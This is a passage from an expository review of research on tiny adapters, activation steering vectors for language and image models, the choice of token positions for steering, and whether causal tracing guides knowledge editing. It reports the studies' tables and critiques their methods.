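*U*, Σ and *V* come from *W* and describe its two strongest input and output directions. The *P*ᵢ are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ, which many weight matrices can share. The method, TinyLoRA, can therefore use as few as one trained parameter for the whole model.

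The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on hard problems from MATH.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) gives two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning across six tests, and training 196 gives 87 per cent of it. The better-known result is that 13 parameters bring the model to 91 per cent on GSM8K after training on that dataset. The size of that improvement is unclear because the paper's text gives the starting score as 76 per cent, while its table gives 88.2. The table lists 76.0 as the score of the smaller 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the figures may be a mix-up, or the two evaluations may have used different prompts. The six-test average is better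 evidence because the gain there is large.

TinyLoRA makes a rank-2 change to every adapted matrix, so unlike a constant vector, what it adds depends on the input. The count of 13 trained parameters also leaves out the frozen *U*, Σ, *V* and *P*ᵢ. It measures how much must be learned in training, not how simple the resulting change is.

### Why reinforcement learning may need less capacity

With so few parameters, supervised training did much worse than reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reached 91 per cent with 13 parameters and 95 per cent with 120, while supervised training on worked solutions reached 83 and 84 per cent. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised training needs 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to do equally well.

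They explain this by the amount of useful information in the training signal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes *k* solutions to a problem and each is marked right or wrong, which gives at most *k* bits. The text of the solutions adds nothing new about the task because the model wrote it. In supervised learning, the signal is the solution's text. At a loss of 0.8 per token, typical of the Tülu-3 runs by Lanpouthakoun and colleagues, a 100-token solution contains about 115 bits. Most of them concern the writer's choice of words, but the training objective doesn't separate those from the bits that matter, so the model has to use capacity on both.

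The argument makes it plausible that small adapters can be enough for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't explain why 13 parameters are enough. With four solutions per problem, three passes over the 7,500 GSM8K problems supply up to 90,000 bits, while thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208. A better explanation, which Morris and colleagues also suggest, is that the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. The effect of typing "To" fits this explanation. The difference between model families fits it too, since Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen for the same performance and barely improved with fewer than five.

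The comparison with supervised learning also varies both the amount of information and the source of the solutions. Supervised learning uses solutions in a different style from the model's own, which can make an already capable model worse, while the other method learns from the model's own solutions. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would show how much of the gap comes from the amount of information.

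Morris and colleagues also cite a less extreme result from *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, as showing that LoRA can match full fine-tuning even at rank 1. A rank-1 LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama still has about 3 million parameters, more than 20 times as many as one vector per layer.

### Image and video generators

It is harder to guess whether a constant vector is enough for less uniform tasks, such as generating pictures that contain the words a user asks for, where every picture needs a different change. Meral and colleagues tested this on eight public image and video models that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning.

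These models are diffusion transformers, which turn random noise into a picture over several dozen steps. At each step, the transformer predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy picture. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), the transformer processes both picture and prompt tokens, with attention between them. Each step takes two passes, a conditional one with the user's prompt and an unconditional one with an empty prompt. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

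Meral and colleagues froze the original model and added a vector to the output of each block. For SD3.5-M, they used separate vectors for picture and text tokens, for the two passes, and for the early and late steps. Within each category, a block's vector is the same for every token, prompt and random seed. The 188 vectors contain 288,768 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA that had produced the improvement.

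They obtained the vectors in two ways. The simple way is to run both models on the same noisy pictures and average the difference between their activations. The other way starts from these averages and trains the vectors to bring the original model's velocities as close as possible to the improved model's. This training doesn't use the reward. The table shows the share of the improved model's reward gain that each kind of vector recovers.

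| Generator | Reward | Averaged differences | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore (predicted human preference) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, trained without a penalty for drifting from the original | PickScore | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct text in the picture | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval (objects match the prompt) | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
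| FLUX.1-dev, all weights trained | HPSv2.1 (predicted human preference) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 1.3B, video | HPSv3 (predicted human preference) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 5B, video, all weights trained | Visual puzzles scored by rules | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The video results are narrower than the image results. Meral and colleagues examined six video models and kept the two whose reward had clearly improved. The 95 per cent interval for the last row is 76 to 106.

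The fitted vectors reproduce much of the improved model's gain on individual cases, as well as its average score. With the vectors, the original model solved 91.4 per cent of the GenEval cases that it had failed without them and the improved model had solved. The improved model solved 93.3 per cent of those cases when it started from different noise. The vectors also reproduced unwanted effects of the PickScore training. The improved model's pictures had 55 per cent of the original colour variation and 52 per cent of the original variety between pictures for the same prompt, and the figures with the vectors were within a percentage point of these.

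Averaging fails for different reasons on different tasks. For PickScore, the averaged vectors point in nearly the right direction but are too short. Lengthening them raises the gain from 0.95 points to 1.23, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. For text in pictures, the averaged vectors point in the wrong direction, and the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to them produces 96 per cent of the fitted vectors' gain on its own. The improved model changes activations differently for each prompt, and these changes largely cancel when averaged. The fitted vectors succeed because they are trained to be constants that the later layers turn into the right changes.

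The improved model's own change therefore need not be close to constant for a constant vector to reproduce the gain. For text in pictures, the vectors recover 94 per cent of the reward but remove only 69 per cent of the difference in velocity between the two models. The remaining difference seems to matter little for the reward.

Constant vectors imitate the changes made by reinforcement learning better than they imitate random changes to the weights. Meral and colleagues tested this by replacing the trained LoRAs with random ones, scaled to have an effect of roughly similar size. Fitted vectors reduced the mismatch with the trained LoRAs by 87 and 69 per cent, and with the random ones by 44 and 33 per cent.

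The vectors can also be trained directly on the reward. When trained from zero with reinforcement learning on SD3.5-M, they reached 103.6 per cent of the LoRA's gain on PickScore and 104.6 per cent on the text task. In a small study, 25 people preferred the resulting pictures to the LoRA's 52 per cent of the time, which is not a detectable difference. So the few per cent missing from the fitted vectors' scores on these two tasks come from the fitting, not from the use of constants.

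### How one shift produces different pictures

The vectors contain no information about the prompt, so the frozen model has to supply it. Meral and colleagues show how with a single attention head. A picture token gives a share *m* of its attention to the text tokens and the rest to other picture tokens. Now shift every text key by one vector *δ*ₖ and every text value by one vector *δ*ᵥ. The share changes to *m*′, where

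*m*′ / (1 − *m*′) = *m* / (1 − *m*) × exp(*q* · *δ*ₖ / √*d*ₖ)

and the head's output changes by

(*m*′ − *m*)(*t* − *p*) + *m*′*δ*ᵥ

Here *q* is the picture token's query, *t* is the average value it reads from the text, and *p* is the average value it reads from the picture.

Suppose the shift doubles the odds in the first formula. A token that had half its attention on the text now has two thirds there, and a token that had a tenth now has 18 per cent. Both take in more of *t*, which depends on the prompt. If the prompt describes a sign that reads "Tacos Save Lives", the extra attention brings in more information about those words. The same vector would bring in information about different words for a different prompt.

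This mechanism depends on shifting some tokens and not others. If a token reads only from the text, as in Wan2.1's cross-attention, the shift *δ*ₖ raises every score equally and has no effect after the softmax. Meral and colleagues checked this prediction on 64 video prompts. A constant added only to the input of the text keys recovered 1 per cent of the gain, while a constant added to the whole text input of the attention layer recovered 95 per cent. (Normalisation of the keys keeps the cancellation from being exact.)

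Similarly, an all-position vector in a language model moves the keys and values of all tokens together. But it also shifts the queries. If a query moves by *δ*, the score of key *k*ⱼ changes by *δ* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*ₖ, which is larger for some keys than for others, so the vector can redirect attention. MLPs can also respond differently to the same shift.

Meral and colleagues tested whether the shift affects the image through the text tokens. They had the image tokens attend to the original model's text keys and values, and left everything else steered. Only 20.5 per cent of the gain on text rendering and 10.5 per cent of the gain on PickScore remained. The same change to the models trained by reinforcement learning left about a quarter of their gains, so both methods work mainly through the text tokens.

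### How few of the vectors are needed

Meral and colleagues then trained smaller sets of vectors for SD3.5-M. One set, applied only to the text tokens in the conditional pass during the early steps, recovered 89.5 per cent of the gain on rendering text in pictures and 73.7 per cent of the gain on PickScore. It has 23 vectors, with 35,328 parameters in total. The LoRA has 531 times as many.

Most of the drop in PickScore comes from leaving out the late steps, since vectors for the early steps recover only 74 per cent even when they act in both passes and on all tokens. Leaving out the unconditional pass slightly increases the gain compared with the full set.

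The text tokens are less important than this result suggests. Vectors trained for the picture tokens alone recovered 91 per cent of the gain on text in pictures and 85 per cent on PickScore, about as much as vectors trained for the text tokens alone. But when Meral and colleagues trained both sets together and then removed the text vectors, the picture vectors kept only 40 per cent of the full set's gain on text in pictures and 1 per cent on PickScore. As with LoRAs that are switched off for part of the sequence, removing positions after training is weak evidence of how well an edit could do if it were trained without those positions.

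Restricting the vectors to text tokens resembles a prompt-only edit, but a language model processes its prompt once, whereas SD3.5-M processes the text tokens again at every step, together with the current state of the picture. The vectors are applied again in each of the 20 early steps, so we can't infer from this result how long the effect of a single prompt edit would last.

### Where a constant is not enough

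The SD3.5-M LoRA has 65 times as many parameters as the vectors, so Meral and colleagues also fitted a LoRA of the same size as the vectors to the same data. After reinforcement learning, this smaller LoRA had no detectable advantage over the vectors in any of the seven models tested. On Wan2.1, it recovered 69.7 per cent of the gain, while the vectors recovered 111.9 per cent.

Input dependence did help after supervised fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a method that teaches an image model a new subject from a few pictures. For six fictional people, the vectors recovered 68 to 83 per cent of the gain in facial similarity and the LoRA recovered 81 to 91 per cent. For four other subjects, the ranges were 73 to 95 per cent for the vectors and 94 to 100 per cent for the LoRA. The vectors captured the general look of a toy cat but lost the details of its painted face.

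These tests differ in what the model had to learn as well as in the training method. Reinforcement learning improved things the original model could sometimes do already, while DreamBooth taught it faces it had never seen. The vectors may fall short because the content is new, not because the training is supervised. Reinforcement learning could hardly test this, since a model that never draws the right face never receives a reward for it.

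Supervised results on language models suggest that the need for new content is only part of why a constant vector falls short. In Adila and colleagues' post-block edit, a constant vector did worse than an input-dependent change, even on question-answering and mathematics tests that require little new knowledge. However, the input-dependent version had more parameters, which could explain some of the difference.

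### The constant part of narrow fine-tuning

The change that supervised fine-tuning makes to activations can still have a strong constant component. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models, each fine-tuned on a single narrow topic, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations separately for each of the first five token positions.

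The average differences reveal the topic of the training. When the researchers translated them into words, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the topic, depending on the kind of model. Adding the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write about the topic in reply to unrelated requests. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model trained on baking wrote about the science of cakes. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the training in 91 per cent of cases after asking the models at most five questions, compared with 39 per cent when it had 50 questions but no access to the results.

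Minder and colleagues believe this is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time, because the training data contains no other texts on which this would raise the loss. They tested this with subspace patching, which at every token replaces the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference with the original model's component. Predictions on the training texts got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the constant part is overfitting. In Gemma they got slightly worse, but a similar swap along unrelated directions also made them somewhat worse.

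If uniform data cause the trace, more varied data should remove it. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. Mixing in unrelated texts also made the Llama model learn the intended false facts less well.

None of this measures how much of the fine-tuning a constant vector could reproduce. The researchers added the vectors to models that were already fine-tuned, and didn't test whether a vector alone could teach the original model the false facts. The DreamBooth results suggest that the original model would pick up the topic but miss many of the details. A constant vector can make a model write about baking, but it probably can't make the model state a particular false oven temperature only when the question calls for it.

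Broad chat training, by contrast, left little or no readable trace, but a constant vector might still reproduce its effects. For text in pictures, a fitted constant vector recovered nearly all of the gain, even though the averaged difference recovered only a fifth.

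## Does steering fewer tokens do less damage?

Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors for mathematics that act at every token, and these help because training rewarded correct answers. Most steering vectors instead push the text towards a concept or mood unrelated to the question, so applying them at every token can make the answers worse.

### Why a push at every token can do harm

Suppose a vector that makes a model write about weddings is added at every token while the model solves a maths problem. After "7 × 8 =", the vector is applied as strongly as anywhere else, although the only useful next token is 56. If each steered token has an independent 1 in 200 chance of being wrong because of the vector, a 200-token solution has about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such errors. Steering only 20 of those tokens raises the chance to about 90 per cent.

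Each token receives the vector once, so it doesn't accumulate within one activation. The damage can still build up across tokens, through attention and the text already written.

Stronger steering makes this worse. Because of normalisation, once the steering term *αv* is much longer than the original activation *h*, the next layer receives almost the same vector whatever *h* was. The position then holds little information about its own token. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the next-token probabilities that a transformer approaches as *α* grows.

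Even steering weak enough to leave the text fluent usually changes more than the target behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models at every prompt and generated token, towards about 50 behaviours each, and had another model rate the answers for 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards disclosing uncertainty made the answers less thorough. They didn't vary the token positions, so we can't tell from these results whether steering fewer tokens would reduce the side effects.

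### Four prompt tokens against every position

Researchers usually train a vector's direction first and then choose its strength by trying a range of values, which takes hundreds of sample answers per vector. Bao and colleagues train the strength *α* and the direction *v* together. This adds no expressive power, because the model receives only the product *αv*, but it affects how well training goes.

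Their optimiser, Adam, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. Because *α* and *v* are multiplied together, a step in either one is scaled by the other, so one learning rate has to shrink as the other grows. For a model of width *n*, they start *α* at *β*√*n* and draw the entries of *v* with variance *λ*/*n*, so the entries of *αv* have a typical size of *β*√*λ* at any width. The learning rate likewise scales with √*n* for *α* and 1/√*n* for *v*. The constants still have to be found by search, but one search per layer is enough for all concepts.

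They compared positions on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model has to follow an instruction while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each vector trains on 72 answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the concept included. GPT-4o-mini also rates the steered answers from 0 to 2 on how well they express the concept (*c*), how well they address the instruction (*i*) and how fluent they are (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

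3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

One low rating sharply lowers the overall score. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.0, although their ordinary average is 1.5.

The table gives the overall score and then the concept score, averaged over ten concepts per model. Every row uses joint training.

| Positions edited | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
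| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First two prompt tokens | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| Last two | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.94 | 1.11 / 1.28 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |
| First four and last four | 0.69 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 1.09 | 1.13 / 1.30 |
| Last eight | 0.61 / 0.85 | 0.74 / 1.12 | 0.92 / 1.24 |

Editing the first two and last two prompt tokens gave the best overall score on all three models. On the Gemma models, the outputs expressed the concept less than they did with the all-position edit, but higher ratings for relevance or fluency made up for this.

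The damage doesn't depend only on the number of edited tokens. The prompts average 13 to 21 tokens and the answers can run to 128, so editing the whole prompt changes far fewer tokens than editing every position. Yet the whole-prompt edit expressed the concept most strongly, and its overall score was lower than the all-position edit's on every model. Editing the last eight prompt tokens also did worse than editing the first four and last four.

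Each score is the best one achieved across a grid of training settings, so a gap of 0.05, like the one on Gemma2-2B, means little. The larger test uses 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. The last three rows of this table use training on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without.

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
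| LoReFT, rank 4 | 0.701 | 0.777 | – |
| Averaged difference, all positions | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Trained vector, all positions, strength chosen afterwards | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Trained vector, all positions, joint training | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| PrOSV, first two and last two prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

PrOSV scores higher than any other vector on each model, but asking for the concept in the prompt works much better on Gemma2-9B. The LoReFT scores come from the original AxBench paper, not a matched run, so they don't show that a constant edit beats an input-dependent one.

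The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of token position. Scores vary between concepts with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the two sets of scores were independent, the leads of 0.02 to 0.03 on the Gemma models could easily be chance, while the lead of 0.12 on Qwen would be about two and a half standard errors. A paired test would be more sensitive because both methods steer towards the same concepts, but Bao and colleagues don't report one.

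The choice of steering strength also matters a good deal. When each vector's strength was chosen using the test answers, the older method scored 1.022 on Gemma2-9B and 1.138 on Qwen, above PrOSV on both. This gave the older method an unfair advantage, because picking the best of many strengths also picks out lucky runs. But the result suggests that badly chosen strengths are part of the reason the older method otherwise scores lower.

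### What steering does to accuracy and control

Bao and colleagues then tested vectors for 50 concepts per model on shortened versions of GSM8K and MMLU, with five worked examples in each prompt. They also rewrote ordinary instructions to forbid the concept that the vector promotes. For example, they paired a vector for night-time themes with a request for places to visit in November without reference to night-time.

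The table shows vectors trained in the ordinary way, on answers that contain the concept. The score for contrary instructions is the overall AxBench score, so a high value means the concept appeared even though the instructions prohibited it.

| Steering | GSM8K, Gemma2-9B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B | Contrary instructions, Gemma2-9B | Contrary instructions, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 97.0 | – | – |
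| Prompting | 88.6 | 93.4 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| All positions | 8.6 | 6.6 | 0.791 | 0.914 |
| All positions, 80% strength | 32.4 | 32.7 | 0.328 | 0.665 |
| All positions, 50% strength | 75.2 | 82.0 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| PrOSV | 68.4 | 78.2 | 0.582 | 0.707 |

At full strength, all-position steering reduces the models' arithmetic scores almost to zero, while PrOSV lowers Qwen's by about 19 points and Gemma2-9B's by about 25. The two methods differ less on MMLU, where Gemma2-9B falls from 74.0 to 54.2 with all-position steering and to 55.4 with PrOSV. This pattern is consistent with errors accumulating over a long solution, since they would accumulate less in a multiple-choice answer.

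Some of the lost accuracy comes from a change in how the models answered rather than a loss of ability. Models steered towards a programming concept sometimes wrote Python code that would compute the right answer but never gave the number, which Bao and colleagues counted as wrong.

On the Gemma models, PrOSV may also have done less damage because it steered less. In answers to these long GSM8K prompts, its concept score was 0.33 against 1.18 for all-position steering on Gemma2-2B, and 0.51 against 0.96 on Gemma2-9B. The comparison is fairer on Qwen, where both kinds of vector scored 1.02 for the concept. Accuracy there was 78.2 per cent with PrOSV and 6.6 per cent with all-position steering, and the rating for addressing the question was 1.91 against 1.19. So in this model, at least, the choice of positions strongly affected the damage. Prompting still did better than either method, with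 a higher concept score (1.55) and higher accuracy.

Vectors applied at all positions were the most resistant to contrary instructions, plausibly because the vector is added again at every answer token. A vector applied only to the prompt influences the answer through attention, where it competes with the contrary instruction.

### Would a weaker push do as well?

Weakening the all-position vectors didn't match PrOSV's combination of accuracy and control. At half strength, their GSM8K accuracy rose above PrOSV's on both models in the table, but they resisted contrary instructions hardly better than prompting did. At 80 per cent strength, they did worse than PrOSV on both tests. On a third model, Gemma2-2B, their GSM8K accuracy was only 33.6 per cent even at half strength, against 50.5 per cent for PrOSV.

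This result has two limits. Bao and colleagues scaled down vectors trained at full strength, and a vector trained at lower strength might do better. They also don't report how the half-strength vectors perform on ordinary instructions, where there is no ban to overcome and half strength might be enough.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steers OLMo 3 7B from the last prompt token onwards, for different numbers of tokens. It measures control on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general ability on MMLU-Pro. For each duration, it uses the steering strength that gives the most control while keeping at least 80 per cent of the unsteered model's ability score. Steering a short stretch of tokens gave most of the control of steering throughout and preserved more ability. In one example, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry" and go on to refuse.

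However, the only available strengths were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. These are so far apart that steering at every token may have used a strength well above or below its best one, so this isn't a full test of weaker steering either.

### How strong a push each position can take

The usable steering strength depends heavily on where the vector is applied. An appendix to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the smallest strength at which most cases begin to produce corrupted text. Every vector listed is an averaged difference, built in the same way.

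| Positions | Gemma-2B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

If the number of steered tokens set the limit, a push at every output token would be much riskier than a push at one prompt token, but the limits are the same. The trouble comes from steering the earlier prompt tokens. (The answers were at most 32 tokens long, so damage that builds up over a long answer wouldn't appear here.)

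Steering the whole prompt may do damage by corrupting the question, which every answer token attends to, or by disturbing the start token, which receives heavy attention. Steering every prompt token except the start token would help distinguish these explanations.

Bao and colleagues' trained vectors show a similar pattern. Before being multiplied by the trained strength, all-position directions are mostly shorter than 10, while prompt-only ones have lengths between 10 and 40. The strengths also differ, so these lengths are only a rough guide to the size of the change to the activations.

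Comparing positions at one shared strength is misleading because their limits differ. At a strength of 10, steering all tokens would already have corrupted most answers, while steering the last prompt token would be far below its limit. That higher limit doesn't make the last prompt token a better place to steer, because steering a single token may also require more strength to have the same effect.

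### Choosing tokens while the model writes

Steering can also skip tokens during the answer. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, make the choice at random. At token *t*, they replace *h*ₜ with

*h*ₜ + *m*ₜ*αv*

where *m*ₜ is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. They build *v* from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation using a few of its many learned features. The vector combines the ten features that are most active in text with the target behaviour compared with neutral text.

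The effect lost by steering fewer tokens depends on the behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95 per cent of the reduction in toxic language, while steering 70 per cent kept over 75 per cent of the effect for fear and sadness. On Gemma-2 2B, going from 87 to 49 per cent of tokens lowered the toxicity reduction only from 0.263 to 0.237, but it cut the gain in fear from 0.251 to 0.108, a larger proportional drop than the drop in tokens steered.

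Another version steers a block of the first 32 or 64 tokens in a randomly chosen share of cases. The paper describes the block as part of the prompt but counts steered tokens as a share of generated ones, so the block is probably the start of the answer. With 90 per cent of cases steered, both block lengths reduced toxicity by 0.23, so steering the second 32 tokens added nothing. For fear, doubling the block nearly doubled the gain, from 0.070 to 0.135. The opening may largely determine whether a text turns toxic, while a fearful tone may need steering for longer.

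Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, rose with the share of steered tokens, and so did repetition. But the steering strength stayed fixed at the highest value that could be applied to every token before the text deteriorated. Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, and they describe strength and share as "substitutable routes" to the same behaviour. If that is right, skipping tokens at random may do little more than weaken the steering.

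Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, choose tokens by need instead. Let *u* be the steering direction with its sign set so that a larger *u* · *h*ₜ means closer agreement with the desired behaviour. Their simpler method, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers a token only if

*u* · *h*ₜ ≤ *τ*

The threshold *τ* is set so that the method steers a given share of tokens, called its budget. Checking each token against the threshold takes one dot product.

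The second method, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also takes recent tokens into account. It converts *u* · *h*ₜ to standard deviations from its usual value, giving *s*ₜ, and measures how far this falls short of a target *s*\*:

*e*ₜ = *s*\* − *s*ₜ

It keeps a running average of the shortfall, *ē*ₜ = (1 − *β*)*ē*ₜ₋₁ + *βe*ₜ, and steers the token with probability

*p*ₜ = *p*₀ + *κ*ₚ*e*ₜ + *κ*ᵢ*ē*ₜ

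cut off at 0 and 1. The constants *κ*ₚ and *κ*ᵢ set how much weight the current token and the running average receive, and *p*₀ is adjusted to fit the budget. With *β* = 0.2, as in the experiments, the average covers roughly the last five tokens. A text that keeps drifting away from the target therefore gets more steering than one with a single stray word.

The table shows how well Gemma-2 2B answers ordinary instructions while a vector steers it away from toxicity. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one. The first figure is with GPT-5 mini as the judge, and the second is with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

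| Method | Budget | Win rate (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | – | 23.0 |
| Every token | 100% | 43.2 / 44.9 | 41.2 |
| Random | 20% | 51.0 / 53.2 | 25.6 |
| Random | 50% | 50.1 / 52.3 | 30.2 |
| Random | 80% | 43.5 / 48.5 | 39.9 |
| CFP | 20% | 53.0 / 56.4 | 23.1 |
| CFP | 50% | 57.1 / 56.4 | 24.5 |
| CFP | 80% | 52.2 / 53.8 | 27.8 |
| CLABS | 20% | 52.5 / 56.4 | 22.8 |
| CLABS | 50% | 56.2 / 55.6 | 23.9 |
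| CLABS | 80% | 51.0 / 52.6 | 26.5 |

The need-based methods also changed behaviour more than random choice did, with two to three times the effect when the fewest tokens were steered. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS kept 89 to 92 per cent of the full effect on emotions. Most of the benefit seems to come from basing the choice on the current token. In a test with half the tokens steered, toxicity fell by 0.12 with a random choice, 0.21 when the choice depended on the current token and 0.24 when it also depended on the running average.

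Steering by need can still do harm for some targets. When CLABS steered with a fear vector and was limited to half the tokens, it kept perplexity at 25.4, compared with 48.6 for steering every token, but both judges still preferred the unsteered answers more often than not.

In the rows for 80 per cent, sparing a random fifth of the tokens hardly reduces the rise in perplexity, but sparing the fifth that already agree best with the target removes about three quarters of it. This fits the idea that steering tokens that need no change causes much of the harm.

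Part of this could be an artefact of the method, though. After each push, Eshraghi and colleagues limit the activation's component along *v* to between 0 and 40. In the toxicity task, *v* points towards toxic text, so an activation that already has a negative component doesn't need steering. According to the published formulas, steering it would raise that component to zero, moving it slightly towards toxicity. CFP and CLABS tend to avoid such tokens, while random and full steering don't.

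With strength and budget equal, the results are good evidence that the choice of tokens matters. They don't show that steering selected tokens works better than steering every token more weakly, because the experiments again tested full steering only at the highest strength that kept the text fluent in calibration.

*One Vector or Many?* (2026) compares the fluency of text produced with a uniform vector and with an edit that treats tokens differently, at settings that leave the same amount of toxicity. Under strong steering, the selective edit gave more fluent text. The advantage was weaker on Gemma than on Granite, and with other toxicity classifiers it was smaller and not always statistically significant. Selecting tokens can therefore be better than just steering less, but the benefit is less certain than comparisons at fixed strength suggest.

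## Does knowing where information sits tell us where to edit?

Patching is a better guide to which token position to edit than to which layer. The argument for using it is that if copying one activation restores a fact or a task, the model must be using that activation, so an edit there should work well. A reliable guide would save a lot of trial and error, because even a short prompt has hundreds of combinations of layer and position.

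### Facts at the last token of a name

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and added random noise to the token vectors of the subject, "Space Needle". Then they restored one activation at a time to its clean value and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered.

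Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer-15 activation at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at this site came from the MLPs in the middle layers. Restoring final-layer activations at the last prompt token also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model predicts the answer from there.

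To check the map, they overwrote facts with a method called ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to the last matrix *W* of one MLP. For an input *z*, the MLP's output changes by

(*v*₀ − *Wk*₀) × (*k*₀ᵀ*C*⁻¹*z*) / (*k*₀ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₀)

Here *k*₀ is the typical input at a chosen token of the subject, *v*₀ is an output that makes the model give the new answer, and *C* describes how inputs vary in ordinary text. The fraction is 1 when *z* = *k*₀ and should be small for unrelated inputs, so the change applies at every position but mainly affects the chosen token. Edits worked best when *k*₀ came from the subject's last token and the MLP was in a middle layer, close to the location found by tracing.

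The formula suggests another possible reason for the result about positions. A *k*₀ from "Space" would also match other names that begin with that word, and one from "downtown" might match prompts about other buildings. Because of the causal mask, the name's last token is the first that can depend on the whole name, so it would be a good place for this kind of edit even if the model retrieved the fact elsewhere.

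### Tracing and the choice of layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. They traced 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J got right, then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

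These figures exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so the last layer's failure probably accounts for most of the 94.7 per cent, leaving little else for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across these combinations, the layer alone explained an average of 58.5 per cent. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 points.

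Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This is plausible because MLPs in quite different layers can deliver a similar vector, through the residual stream, to the layers that use it.

Later work supports the conclusion about layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the tests on models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing found little. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so errors in tracing don't explain the low correlation. Park and Jo choose which layers to edit by trying edits in them.

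The layer where tracing locates a fact can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the fact about where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and at layer 20 for a third phrasing.

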